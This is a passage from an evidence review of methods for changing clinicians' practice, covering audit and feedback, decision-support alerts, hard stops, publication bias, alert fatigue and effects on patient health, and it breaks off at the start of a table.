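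Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, put the letter's cost at 5.50 Canadian dollars per doctor, not counting the prescription database, which already existed. Doctors wrote roughly 1.8 fewer prescriptions each over the six months, so each prescription avoided cost about 3 dollars.

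## What distinguishes larger effects from smaller ones

The English letter reduced antibiotic prescribing and the Swiss charts did not, but several explanations fit both results. Researchers have tried to narrow them down with meta-regression, which looks for patterns across many trials, and with trials that directly compare two versions of a strategy, but the two methods often give conflicting results.

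Nearly all research on what distinguishes larger effects from smaller ones concerns feedback and decision support. Meta-regression explained little of the variation in the effects of outreach visits, and most trial reports give too little detail about opinion leaders' activities for reviewers to relate them to the results.

### Room to improve

Low baseline adherence is the most consistent predictor of a large effect, for both feedback and decision support. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes two trials that show how much baseline adherence matters when effects are measured in percentage points.

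In 25 hospitals in rural China, doctors received guidelines and training on antibiotics for children with colds and similar infections. At monthly meetings, the 10% of doctors who prescribed the most had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Within six months, the share of these children who got antibiotics fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% under usual care. Adjusted for the different starting points, the programme's effect was a reduction of 29 percentage points.

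In a trial involving 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, feedback combined with outreach visits and on-screen support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%.

In percentage points, the Chinese programme's effect was almost 15 times as large as that of the Yorkshire package, which could have gained at most 7.2 points even by eliminating every risky prescription. The Yorkshire package removed 28% of the risky prescriptions, while the Chinese programme removed about 42% of the antibiotics that children would otherwise have received (29 ÷ 69). The Chinese programme's relative reduction was therefore only one and a half times as large.

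For decision support, Kwan and colleagues found that trials with below-median baseline adherence gained 3.2 points more than the others (95% CI 0 to 6.4). Part of this difference may be an artefact, because they used adherence in the control group as the baseline when a trial had no measurement from before the intervention. If chance makes that figure 5 points too low, it also makes the trial's effect look 5 points too large.

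A low baseline can also reflect obstacles outside the doctor's control. The Yorkshire package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which depend on what patients do. Ivers and Foy advise against feedback where there is little left to improve, but add that a very large shortfall may need more than feedback.

### Features of feedback

The current Cochrane review, *Audit and feedback*, used meta-regression to look for features that go with larger effects, after allowing for baseline adherence and the number of co-interventions. Six did:

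- figures for the individual doctor rather than the team
- comparison with top performers or a benchmark
- a local champion whom the doctor already knew
- interactive delivery, such as a discussion, rather than only a lecture or a document
- facilitation, meaning help with engaging with the feedback
- an action plan for improvement

The number of practices the feedback covered made no significant difference, and neither did comparison with the average of all peers or involving doctors in writing the action plan.

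It makes sense that comparing doctors with top performers has a larger effect than comparing them with the average. About half of all doctors already do better than a typical colleague, so a comparison with the average gives them no reason to change. The first Swiss trial compared doctors with the average, whereas the Ontario letter also showed the rate of the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors.

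Other associations could easily have a different cause. A hospital where a respected colleague will champion a project may be keener on change than one where nobody volunteers, and might have improved with an ordinary report. Champions are also expensive on a large scale, and Ivers and Foy call the return on the investment uncertain.

In a 2014 meta-regression, Ivers and colleagues tested some of the same features in 98 comparisons from 62 trials. The table shows the 2014 estimates beside the current findings.

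| Feature | 2014 estimates, in points | Current review |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Supervisor or respected colleague 25.2, researchers 15.2 | Larger effects with a local champion |
| Format | Written 20.7, written and verbal 19.1, verbal 12.8 (not significant) | Larger effects with interactive delivery |
| Action plan | Plan and target 23.2, neither 18.2, plan only 17.2, target only 10.9 | Larger effects with an action plan |
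| Frequency | Up to weekly 27.6, up to monthly 18.5, less often 14.0, once 7.5 | Smaller effects with repeated delivery |

The two analyses had consistent results on who should deliver the feedback, but their estimates for how often to give it went in opposite directions. In the 2014 analysis, an action plan alone did no better than having neither a plan nor a target, and written feedback had the highest estimated effect of any format.

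The 2014 estimates are also far too high to use as forecasts. The median effect in the same trials was 4.4 points, but the category estimates for each feature average about 17.4. The model seems to have given every category equal weight, even rare ones. For example, non-physicians made up 16 of the 98 comparisons but had an estimated effect of 23.7 points, against 11.0 for physicians. Only the gaps between categories are informative, such as the 20 points between weekly and one-off feedback.

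### The conflict over repeated feedback

That 20-point gap is based on five comparisons with weekly feedback, two of which were already available in 2002. The estimates for less frequent feedback were unstable too. Among trials published by 2002, feedback given less than monthly had an estimated effect of 1.1 points, compared with 10.0 for a single report. By 2010, the estimates from the same kind of model were 14.0 and 7.5 points, respectively. A programme designer would therefore have chosen a single report based on the earlier analysis but several reports based on the later one.

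Even a stable association would not show that repetition causes larger or smaller effects. Researchers choose how often to send feedback, and they may well choose more reports for habits that they expect to be stubborn. Suppose that repeating feedback always adds 2 points, but that researchers mostly use it for hard problems:

| Feedback | Effect on easy problems | Effect on hard problems | Trials (easy, hard) | Average effect |
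|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 points | 2 points | 8, 2 | 8.4 points |
| Repeated | 12 points | 4 points | 2, 8 | 5.6 points |

In a meta-regression of these invented trials, repeated feedback would appear 2.8 points worse, although it does 2 points better on both kinds of problem. The current review adjusted for baseline adherence and co-interventions, but ingrained habit and forgetfulness can produce the same baseline. Bias could also make repeated feedback look better than it is, because researchers with the staff to send weekly reports probably run better programmes in other respects. This might explain the 2014 result.

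Ivers and colleagues warned that a relationship across trials may not hold within any of them, a problem statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Ivers and Foy report the newer finding but still recommend regular feedback, on the theory that a doctor can easily set one report aside but finds it harder to ignore a gap that keeps reappearing. Their position is reasonable because the association is weak evidence against the theory. However, the associations in favour of champions and action plans come from the same kind of analysis, so they deserve the same caution.

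### What direct comparisons of feedback confirm

Randomising doctors to two versions of feedback avoids the problem, because both groups then face the same task. For a long time researchers rarely did this. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback*, a 2005 paper, looked for practical advice for a health service planning feedback on diabetes care, such as whether to post the results or deliver them in person. It drew on a systematic review of 85 trials, only five of which compared methods of feedback directly.

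Direct comparisons in the current Cochrane review support two design choices for feedback. Comparing doctors with their peers works better than giving them no comparison. Feedback also works better when its design lets doctors pick out the most important clinical problems and act on them. According to the review, its other conclusions need confirmation.

A trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, which Ivers and Foy also describe, gives some support to interactive delivery and facilitation. All the hospitals received feedback on their care of sick children. In one group it came in writing, with guidelines and lectures. The other group received it face to face, along with training, supervision and a local facilitator who helped staff solve problems. After 18 months, adherence was higher in the second group on several measures:

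| Practice | Written feedback | Face-to-face feedback and support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin, an antibiotic, given once a day | 74.4% | 89.2% | 14.8 points |
| A first, larger dose of quinine for malaria | 66.7% | 91.9% | 25.2 points |
| Enough intravenous fluid for severe dehydration | 40.6% | 67.2% | 26.6 points |

These differences are large given that both groups received help. But the trial cannot show whether the conversation, the facilitator or the supervision mattered most, and with so few hospitals, one or two good managers could have strongly influenced the results.

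### Features of decision support

Kwan and colleagues found that two design features were associated with larger effects. Systems that made doctors acknowledge the advice and record a reason for not following it had effects 4.8 points larger than other systems (95% CI 0.1 to 9.6). Systems that let doctors carry out the recommended action from the prompt, for example by ordering a test with one click, had effects 4.4 points larger (0.9 to 7.9).

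Both findings are fragile. The analysis included 28 features, so one or two could look important by chance at the usual 5% significance level. When Kwan and colleagues put the strongest predictors into one model, both design features dropped out, while low baseline adherence and treating children remained. Treating children was associated with an extra 13.6 points, but that estimate came from only nine trials. Heterogeneity was essentially unchanged.

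Several things designers often recommend showed no clear benefit. Systems developed in consultation with users did 0.1 points better than others, and those designed around the doctor's workflow did 1.2 points better. Systems that showed supporting information on screen did 1.1 points worse. This last result fits McDonald's finding that doctors did not read the articles he supplied, but the confidence intervals for all three estimates include useful gains as well as losses.

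*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) includes 66 trials that directly compared two forms of decision support. Its results for three features can be compared with those of the meta-regression, though the definitions of the features differ slightly.

| Feature | Across trials (Kwan and colleagues) | Direct comparisons (Van de Velde and colleagues) |
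|---|---|---|
| Doctor must respond to the advice | +4.8 points (0.1 to 9.6) | +0.1 in one trial; median −2.0 in three others |
| Advice appears automatically | +2.4 points (−3.5 to 8.2) | Median +22.2 in three trials |
| Advice is specific to the patient | −4.4 points (−9.8 to 1.0) | +6.2 in one trial; median +3.0 in three others |

The methods give conflicting results for all three features. Direct comparisons are more reliable in principle, but there are only three or four for each feature, and Van de Velde and colleagues judged 43 of the 66 trials to be at high risk of bias. Contamination was one of the most common reasons, and it might hide a benefit of requiring a response.

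The result for automatic advice is the most plausible, despite the small number of trials, because a doctor who has forgotten an overdue test has no reason to open a tool that would mention it. In one trial, showing the advice automatically raised the share of relevant cases in which doctors saw it by 11 percentage points.

The kind of change also seems to matter. Decision support gained 4.0 points more when it encouraged neglected care than when it discouraged unnecessary care (95% CI 0.1 to 7.9). Prompts help with forgetting, which more often leads people to omit an action than to take an unnecessary one. Feedback showed the opposite pattern in 2014, with an estimated 22.5 points for reducing a behaviour and 15.6 for increasing one. These results don't establish that health services should use prompts for neglected care and feedback for overuse, because only 11 feedback comparisons aimed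 at a reduction, and in the trials published by 2002 feedback had a larger effect when it aimed to increase a behaviour.

### Combining strategies

Squires, Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions*, examined 25 systematic reviews and found no compelling evidence that multifaceted interventions work better. The case for them is that doctors depart from guidelines for several reasons at once, so a programme that tackles more of those reasons should have a larger effect.

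The most informative of those reviews covered ways of putting guidelines into practice. The number of components, which ranged from one to seven across its 208 studies, had no significant relationship with the size of the effect. Another review, of methods to reduce unnecessary imaging, found the same. Eight reviews discussed studies that compared a combination with a single strategy. The combinations generally did better in four of these reviews and had mixed or poor results in the other four.

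The 2009 review of on-screen reminders doesn't show that single strategies do better, though Squires and colleagues also cite it as evidence that they do. Reminders improved adherence by a median of 5.7 points on their own and by 1.9 points when researchers added them to strategies that both groups received. The second figure excludes the effect of those other strategies.

The current feedback review found larger effects in trials with more co-interventions, a more favourable conclusion than that of Squires and colleagues. Both findings come from comparisons across trials, so they have the same weakness as the findings on repeated feedback. Researchers may save elaborate programmes for difficult problems, or give them more money and more committed staff.

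Direct comparisons suggest that combining strategies brings a small benefit. In the trials that Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed, adding another strategy aimed at professionals, such as teaching or an opinion leader, to decision support raised adherence by a median of 4.8 points (IQR −3.9 to 10.8; three trials). Adding a strategy aimed at patients, such as education, raised it by 3.1 points (IQR −2.0 to 5.0; ten trials). Both ranges extend below zero, so some additions achieved nothing. Reminders also add only a little when doctors already receive other help, about 4 points on paper and 1.9 on screen.

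Which interventions a health service adds probably matters more than how many. Ivers and Foy think outreach visits add most to feedback when doctors do not know how to respond to their figures. A visitor can explain how to respond, which a second written report probably cannot do.

### Tailoring to local obstacles

Tailoring means finding out what stops clinicians from following a recommendation and choosing a strategy to match. If nurses on a ward know how to prevent pressure sores but lack the right mattresses, a tailored programme would order mattresses rather than teach prevention. Kwan and colleagues suspect that decision support often disappoints because hospitals install alerts for convenience, without matching them to the obstacle. They point out that a pop-up about the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic does little for a doctor whose main worry is that a very sick patient will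 get worse.

The Cochrane review *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, which its authors updated in February 2026, includes 79 trials. It concludes that tailoring probably improves practice slightly, with moderate certainty. The pooled odds ratios are easier to interpret as percentages, here starting from adherence of 50%:

| Comparison | Trials pooled | Odds ratio (95% CI) | Adherence rises from 50% to |
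|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored strategy against an untailored one | 23 | 1.49 (1.26 to 1.75) | 59.8% |
| Tailored strategy against no strategy | 24 | 1.34 (1.17 to 1.53) | 57.3% |

A gain of nearly 10 points over another strategy would be more than slight by the standards of this field. But the two results fit together badly. Tailored strategies apparently beat untailored ones by more than they beat doing nothing. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the implied effect of an untailored strategy compared with nothing:

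1.34 ÷ 1.49 = 0.90

An odds ratio below 1 would mean that untailored strategies make practice worse, which contradicts most of the trials in the earlier sections. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the discrepancy. The trials against untailored strategies were also smaller, with about 113 professionals each compared with 344, so unpublished failures are more likely to have inflated their result. The tailored groups may also have received more help, since researchers who have just interviewed a clinic's staff about their problems may give that clinic more attention than one to which they post a standard package.

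Tailoring probably helps, but by less than 10 points. It also depends on correctly identifying what stops clinicians from changing their practice, and a programme that relies on their own accounts may miss obstacles such as forgetting.

### Defaults and hard stops

All of these strategies leave the decision with the doctor, who can ignore the advice without penalty. Software can also make the recommended choice easier than the alternative, or block the alternative.

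A default is the option that applies unless the doctor changes it. For example, an ordering screen might fill in five days for a course of antibiotics, so that a doctor who wants ten has to type the number. Defaults go a step further than prompts that doctors can act on directly, because the recommended action needs no click at all. Ivers and Foy suggest that redesigning choices in this way could also strengthen feedback. But a default also takes effect when the doctor is not paying attention, so a hurried doctor may prescribe five days of treatment to a patient who needs ten.

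A hard stop blocks an order. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes it from a soft stop, which only warns the clinician, and a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician completes a deliberately inconvenient procedure.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a nearly hard stop that Brian Strom and colleagues tested in two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. It was meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order. To get the antibiotic anyway, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy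 or enter that it was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already standard practice.

The researchers randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians and counted how often they did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians in the hard-stop group did not reorder it after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The difference of almost 44 percentage points is many times the average gain from decision support.

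Strom and Schinnar wrote that clinicians with the hard stop were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians placed again fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The outcome measure also favors the alert, since a clinician who got the drug by phone half an hour later may count as a success. The share of desired responses declined steadily after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

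The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group did not get needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive preventive doses of it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured anyone. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

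Although the trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, the alert affected only 52 patients. Four of them, about one in 13, had a delay. Whether those delays were justified depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say this remains unclear because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

A simple calculation shows what would have to be known. Let *p* be the share of blocked orders that were in fact right for the patient, *B* the average harm avoided by blocking a wrong order, and *H* the average harm done by blocking a right one. The average benefit per blocked order is then:

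(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

If 10% of the blocked orders were right, the hard stop does more good than harm as long as *H* is less than nine times *B*. If half were right, it does so only if *H* is less than *B*. A hard stop therefore suits rules with very few exceptions, or exceptions that can safely wait. The warfarin rule did not fit that description well. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year in its hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV.

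A soft warning carries less of this risk because the doctor can override it at once when the rule is wrong, and asking for a written reason keeps that advantage. In the trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues, doctors who had to justify each antibiotic could still prescribe it immediately, and their unnecessary prescribing fell by an amount equal to about half the control group's remaining rate. The hard stop also cut reorders by about half. These results make it worth trying a written reason before a block, but they do not show that it works as well, because the two trials dealt with different decisions and measured them differently.

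## How the effects hold up in routine use and at scale

A hospital that introduces reminders or feedback may see a smaller improvement than the average published trial found. Researchers may have left failed trials unpublished, staff may ignore a system that no research team is promoting, and doctors may return to old habits. One advantage of routine programmes is that the people running them can keep correcting their faults.

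### Publication bias and small trials

Publication bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. A journal may reject a disappointing trial, or the researchers may never write it up. The bias is worst among small trials, because chance affects their results more and only a large effect can reach statistical significance.

Suppose a strategy always raises adherence by 2 percentage points, and researchers publish only statistically significant gains. A small trial with a standard error of 5 points must show a gain of at least 9.8 points (1.96 × 5) to be published. About 6% of such trials will do so by luck, and their average result will be about 12 points. A large trial with a standard error of 1 point needs a gain of only about 2 points. About half of such trials will reach that threshold, and their average result will be about 2.8 points.

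Reviewers check whether small trials report larger effects than large ones, a pattern called a small-study effect. Publication bias can cause this pattern, but a strategy may also work better in small trials because a research team can train every doctor in person on two wards but not in 200 practices. In that case, a health service with 200 practices may see a smaller effect than the small trials reported.

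Kwan and colleagues pooled trials of decision support and found that those with fewer patients than the median of 2,237 had effects 3.7 points larger than the rest (95% CI 0.2 to 7.3). If both halves counted equally towards the overall mean of 5.8 points, the effect was about 4 points in the larger trials and nearly 8 in the smaller ones. Adjusting for baseline adherence and for whether trials treated children reduced the difference to 2.4 points (95% CI −0.8 to 5.7), which could easily be due to chance.

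In the same analysis, trials with few clinicians had effects only 0.2 points larger than trials with many, which fits poorly with publication bias. Most of the trials randomised clinicians or groups of them, so the number of clinicians should affect a trial's precision more than the number of patients does. However, the confidence interval for this difference runs from −5.7 to 6.2 points, so the evidence is weak. Trials of the other strategies show no consistent pattern either. Small trials of computer-generated paper reminders had much larger effects than large ones, but small and large trials of opinion leaders had similar effects.

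### The complete records of two nudge units

The surest way to avoid publication bias is to obtain every trial, published or not. This is rarely possible, but DellaVigna and Linos (2022) did this for nudges in *RCTs to Scale*. Nudges, such as reminders and comparisons with peers, change how people encounter a choice without removing options or significantly changing financial incentives.

DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of all trials run since 2015 by two "nudge units" that design and test such methods for American federal and local government. They compared these results with those of trials in academic journals. The sample sizes in the table come from the 2020 working paper of *RCTs to Scale*.

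| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Relative increase | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The average effect in the journals was about six times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academic trials involved more face-to-face contact, while the government units relied more on letters and emails.

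The published results show signs of selection. Papers whose strongest result was just above the threshold for significance were more than four times as common as those whose strongest result was just below it. The nudge units' records showed no such imbalance. The government trials that directly involved academics had an average effect of only 1.0 point, so a lack of academic expertise does not seem to explain the smaller effects.

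DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who worked on nudges professionally came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points, perhaps because they had seen unpublished failures.

Dividing the clinical averages by six would be a mistake, because most of the government trials tested messages to the public, such as a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to save for retirement. Disappointing clinical results also seem to be published more often. For example, about a quarter of outcomes in the current Cochrane review of feedback showed no improvement.

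The pattern is similar in a review of 42 randomised trials of nudges aimed at clinicians, drawn from recent Cochrane reviews. Of 57 outcomes, 49 changed in the intended direction, but only 30 did so significantly. The median odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes was 1.62. From the 39.4% baseline in the decision-support trials, that would be a gain of about 12 percentage points. This probably overstates the effect of a nudge alone, because about half the trials combined nudges with other strategies and the reviewers did not correct for publication bias.

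The letters about antibiotics in England and Ontario are closer to what the nudge units did. Their relative effects were 3.3% and 5%, even smaller than the nudge units' 8%.

### The dispute over the average nudge

When researchers cannot obtain unpublished trials, they have to estimate what is missing, and their estimates depend heavily on the method. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, or 43% of a standard deviation between groups. They found moderate publication bias but did not correct their main figure for it.

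*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging several corrections for publication bias. The resulting estimate was 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other corrections and reported estimates from −0.01 to 0.08.

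Maier and colleagues calculated that the data were about as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not, so "no evidence" here does not mean evidence of no effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

The results were worse for the kinds of nudge most like feedback and reminders. The corrected average effect was 0.00 for nudges that provide information, including comparisons with other people, and 0.01 for those that assist a decision, including reminders. In both cases the evidence favoured an average of zero. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had an average effect of 0.12, but the evidence was inconclusive.

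Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume a bell-shaped distribution of true effects. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. A bell curve centred near zero would produce almost as many negative estimates, so the models treat the missing ones as unpublished. But perhaps most nudges have a small positive effect and a few have a large one. If so, few negative results are missing. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

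This is a good reason to doubt that the average effect is exactly zero. Replication Index also recommends looking at the average of the positive effects alone, which it estimates at 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Those figures are of little use for planning, because an organisation would have to know in advance that its own nudge would have a positive effect. Even if nudges did nothing on average, and their effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive effects would average 0.40.

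*Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers cannot yet reliably predict how well the effects of these interventions generalize. It also cites a meta-analysis of preregistered trials that found an average effect of 0.23, without correcting for publication bias. In preregistered trials, researchers commit to a plan before they see the results, so they have less freedom to choose a flattering analysis. The original figure of 0.43 was probably much too high, but the case for an average of zero is weaker than the title of the reply by Maier and colleagues suggests.

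### How often clinicians use decision support

A system can also have less effect than expected because few people use it. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used them in 34.2% of opportunities (95% CI 23.2% to 47.1%).

That average combines different measures. Some studies counted individual events, such as alerts, and found that clinicians responded to 26.1% of them. Others counted patients, and clinicians used the system for 32.9% of them. Even in studies that counted every clinician who had used the system at least once, the figure was only 65.6%.

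If decision support changes care only when clinicians use it, the average gain of 5.8 points across all patients implies a much larger gain among those for whom they did:

5.8 ÷ 0.342 = 17 points

This figure is rough, because the two reviews cover different studies and a doctor may remember an earlier alert when treating the next patient. Still, it suggests that some systems with good advice fail because clinicians seldom use them.

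A trial compares everyone who had access to the system with everyone who did not, so its result already reflects low use by clinicians. It overstates the routine effect only if clinicians use the system less after the trial ends, which seems likely where researchers had trained them and encouraged them to use it.

Only 55 (12.4%) of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified for the review reported use. Reporting guidelines published in 2011 recommended including this figure, but later studies were only slightly more likely to do so (13.2%, compared with 11.9% before). Kouri and colleagues suspect that true use is lower than 34%, because researchers may prefer not to publish low figures.

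Clinicians used systems more when the developers had checked that the necessary patient data were available and accurate, and when the programme dealt with other obstacles, such as the cost of a drug. These findings are tentative, because the researchers tested 52 features and only seven of the programmes had tackled other obstacles. They are plausible, though, since a doctor who is prompted to prescribe a drug that the patient cannot afford has little reason to look at the next prompt.

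### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many, especially when most don't matter for the patient. A doctor who has dismissed 20 irrelevant warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a January 2026 study, reports that doctors can override more than 90% of medication alerts and that false alarms can make overriding a habit.

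*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, cites an earlier study of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert, or may have already seen the same one. If 87% of warnings were wrong for the patient, an 87% override rate could be ideal. Hospitals need to know how many of the overridden alerts mattered.

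The December 2025 review describes an American hospital that examined its new alert system. The system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four useful ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, or about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four useful alerts, a third of the alerts would now be useful, up from one in 12.

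The evidence that the number of alerts causes the problem is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. However, the busiest wards may have had both more alerts and less time to read them.

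Alert fatigue could make a hospital's results worse than those in the trials, even if every trial was accurate. A trial usually tests one new system at a time, whereas a hospital may run dozens. Each new alert can draw attention from the others, and a trial that measures only the behaviour its own alert targets will not detect this loss. A hospital therefore cannot add up the gains from separate trials. Kwan and colleagues analysed 122 trials, and researchers had considered alert fatigue when designing the system in only 17 of them. The effects in those 17 trials were 1.7 points larger than in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

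### What happens when a programme ends

Daniella Meeker's team followed the practices in its antibiotic trial for another 12 months after ending the interventions, and published the results in 2017. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices where doctors had been typing a reason for each antibiotic, and from 4.8% to 6.3% where they had been receiving comparisons with top-performing colleagues. It fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices.

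After the interventions ended, the advantage over the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 for requiring a written reason, and from 9.4 to 5.5 for peer comparison. Improvement in the control group accounted for part of both declines, but the written reason lost more of its effect than peer comparison did. It had worked by interrupting the prescribing decision, which no longer happened once the requirement was removed. Peer comparison may have changed what doctors considered normal prescribing, which they could remember without another email.

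The printed suggestions in McDonald's 1976 trial also seem to have had no lasting effect. Effects can fade even while a programme is still running, as they did with the hard stop for warfarin after three months. A health service that wants the benefit of reminders should expect to keep running them and checking that they work.

### National audits

Some feedback programmes have no planned end. In the United Kingdom, national clinical audits measure care for conditions such as stroke, cancer and diabetes and report the results back to health services. They reach far more clinicians than any trial, but it is hard to tell how much they change practice.

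When every hospital receives the audit, there is no control group, so a rise in adherence may be due to a new guideline, extra funding or better record-keeping rather than to feedback. In Meeker's trial, even the control group improved by 11 percentage points.

Improvement among the worst-scoring hospitals is especially easy to misread. If a hospital's true adherence is 60% and the audit checks 50 of its patients, chance will often move the result by 7 points in either direction. If that hospital scores 50% one year, it will probably score higher the next, even if its care doesn't change. This regression to the mean makes feedback to poor performers look effective even when it isn't.

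An audit programme can get around these problems by randomising hospitals to start at different times or to receive different versions of the feedback. Comparing versions shows which is better, but not how much feedback achieves overall.

### Whether routine programmes get better with practice

Trials may also underestimate what a permanent programme can achieve. A trial usually tests one version of a strategy, often the researchers' first attempt, while a health service can drop what fails and improve the rest. DellaVigna and Linos make this argument about nudges. Their 1.4-point figure averages every version the units tried, but a government agency can adopt the best version from each trial and build on it, so they think 1.4 points is probably a lower bound.

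There is some evidence that national audits have improved their feedback methods. Khan, Alderson and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, checked British audit reports against a list of good practices drawn from research, theory and expert opinion.

| Feature of the report | 2015 (23 reports) | 2017 (20 reports) | 2019 (14 reports) |
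|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations linked to the audit's standards | 26% | 80% | 93% |
| Action plan says who should do what, and when | 39% | 95% | 100% |
| National results compared with an achievable benchmark, such as the top 10% | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| Data less than six months old | 9% | 5% | 0% |

The reports became much more specific about what hospitals should do. Official guidance on writing such reports appeared in 2016, between the first two checks, but Khan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it caused the change. The number of reports also fell, partly because six heart audits merged into one, so the later columns cover a slightly different set of programmes.

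The data did not become more recent. Doctors may dismiss old figures, although the Ontario letter worked despite using them. Some audits now put newer results online, but usually without recommendations or an action plan.

Better reports do not necessarily lead to better care. Khan and colleagues measured what the reports contained, not what hospitals did after reading them. Part of the list is also based on the 2012 Cochrane review, and the current edition does not confirm that review's support for repeated feedback. Similarly, clinicians reportedly accepted one hospital's alert system better after a redesign removed three quarters of the alerts, but the account of the redesign does not report safer prescribing.

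Khan and colleagues suggest using national audits as "implementation laboratories", in which researchers run a series of randomised comparisons within the existing programme. Each comparison would test a change to the feedback, and the audit would keep the changes that worked. The hospitals and measurements are already in place, which makes it easier to recruit the large numbers that such comparisons need.

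## Whether better adherence improves patients' health, and at what cost

Most trials of these strategies measured only what clinicians did. The few that also measured patients' health usually found little or no change. This is roughly what one would expect, because a gain of a few percentage points in adherence produces a much smaller gain in health.

### How a gain shrinks on its way to patients

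Suppose decision support raises the share of patients who receive a certain drug by 5.8 percentage points, the average effect in the 2020 meta-analysis. The drug prevents 2 heart attacks for every 100 people who take it. Among 1,000 patients, 58 more will receive the drug, and the number of heart attacks it prevents is:

58 × 0.02 = 1.16

Most of the 58 gain nothing, because they would have stayed well without the drug or have a heart attack despite it.

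The true figure could easily be lower. If a quarter of the 58 never take their tablets, the drug prevents only about 0.9 heart attacks. More steps lie between a reminder to order a test and any benefit to health, since the test must find something, the doctor must act on the result and the treatment must work.

A health service with 100,000 such patients would still prevent about 116 heart attacks, which is well worth a cheap change to its software. Kwan and colleagues make this argument for vaccination and cancer screening, where small increases in uptake bring worthwhile benefits across a population. They add that many other recommendations have a weaker link to patients' health, and a small gain in adherence to those may not justify another source of frustration with the software.

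A benefit of this size is almost impossible to detect in a trial. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart attack without the drug and 8% with it. If adherence is 39.4% in the control group and 45.2% in the intervention group, the heart attack rates will be 9.21% and 9.10%. A trial would need about a million patients per group to detect that difference reliably, before correcting for clustering.

### What trials found about patients' health

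Thirty of the decision-support trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed reported how many patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, or avoided an event such as bleeding, readmission or death. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points (IQR −0.7 to 1.9). Average blood pressure barely changed, with median diastolic pressure (the lower reading) falling by 1 mm Hg and median systolic pressure rising by 1 mm Hg.

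Patient outcomes improved by 0.3 points and adherence by 5.8 points, which suggests that about one in 20 of the additional patients who received recommended care benefited measurably. This estimate is rough because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and they come from different sets of trials. Many of the 30 trials also measured outcomes such as blood pressure, which are easier to improve with treatment than death rates.

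The evidence for the other strategies is thinner:

| Strategy | Studies of patients' health | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
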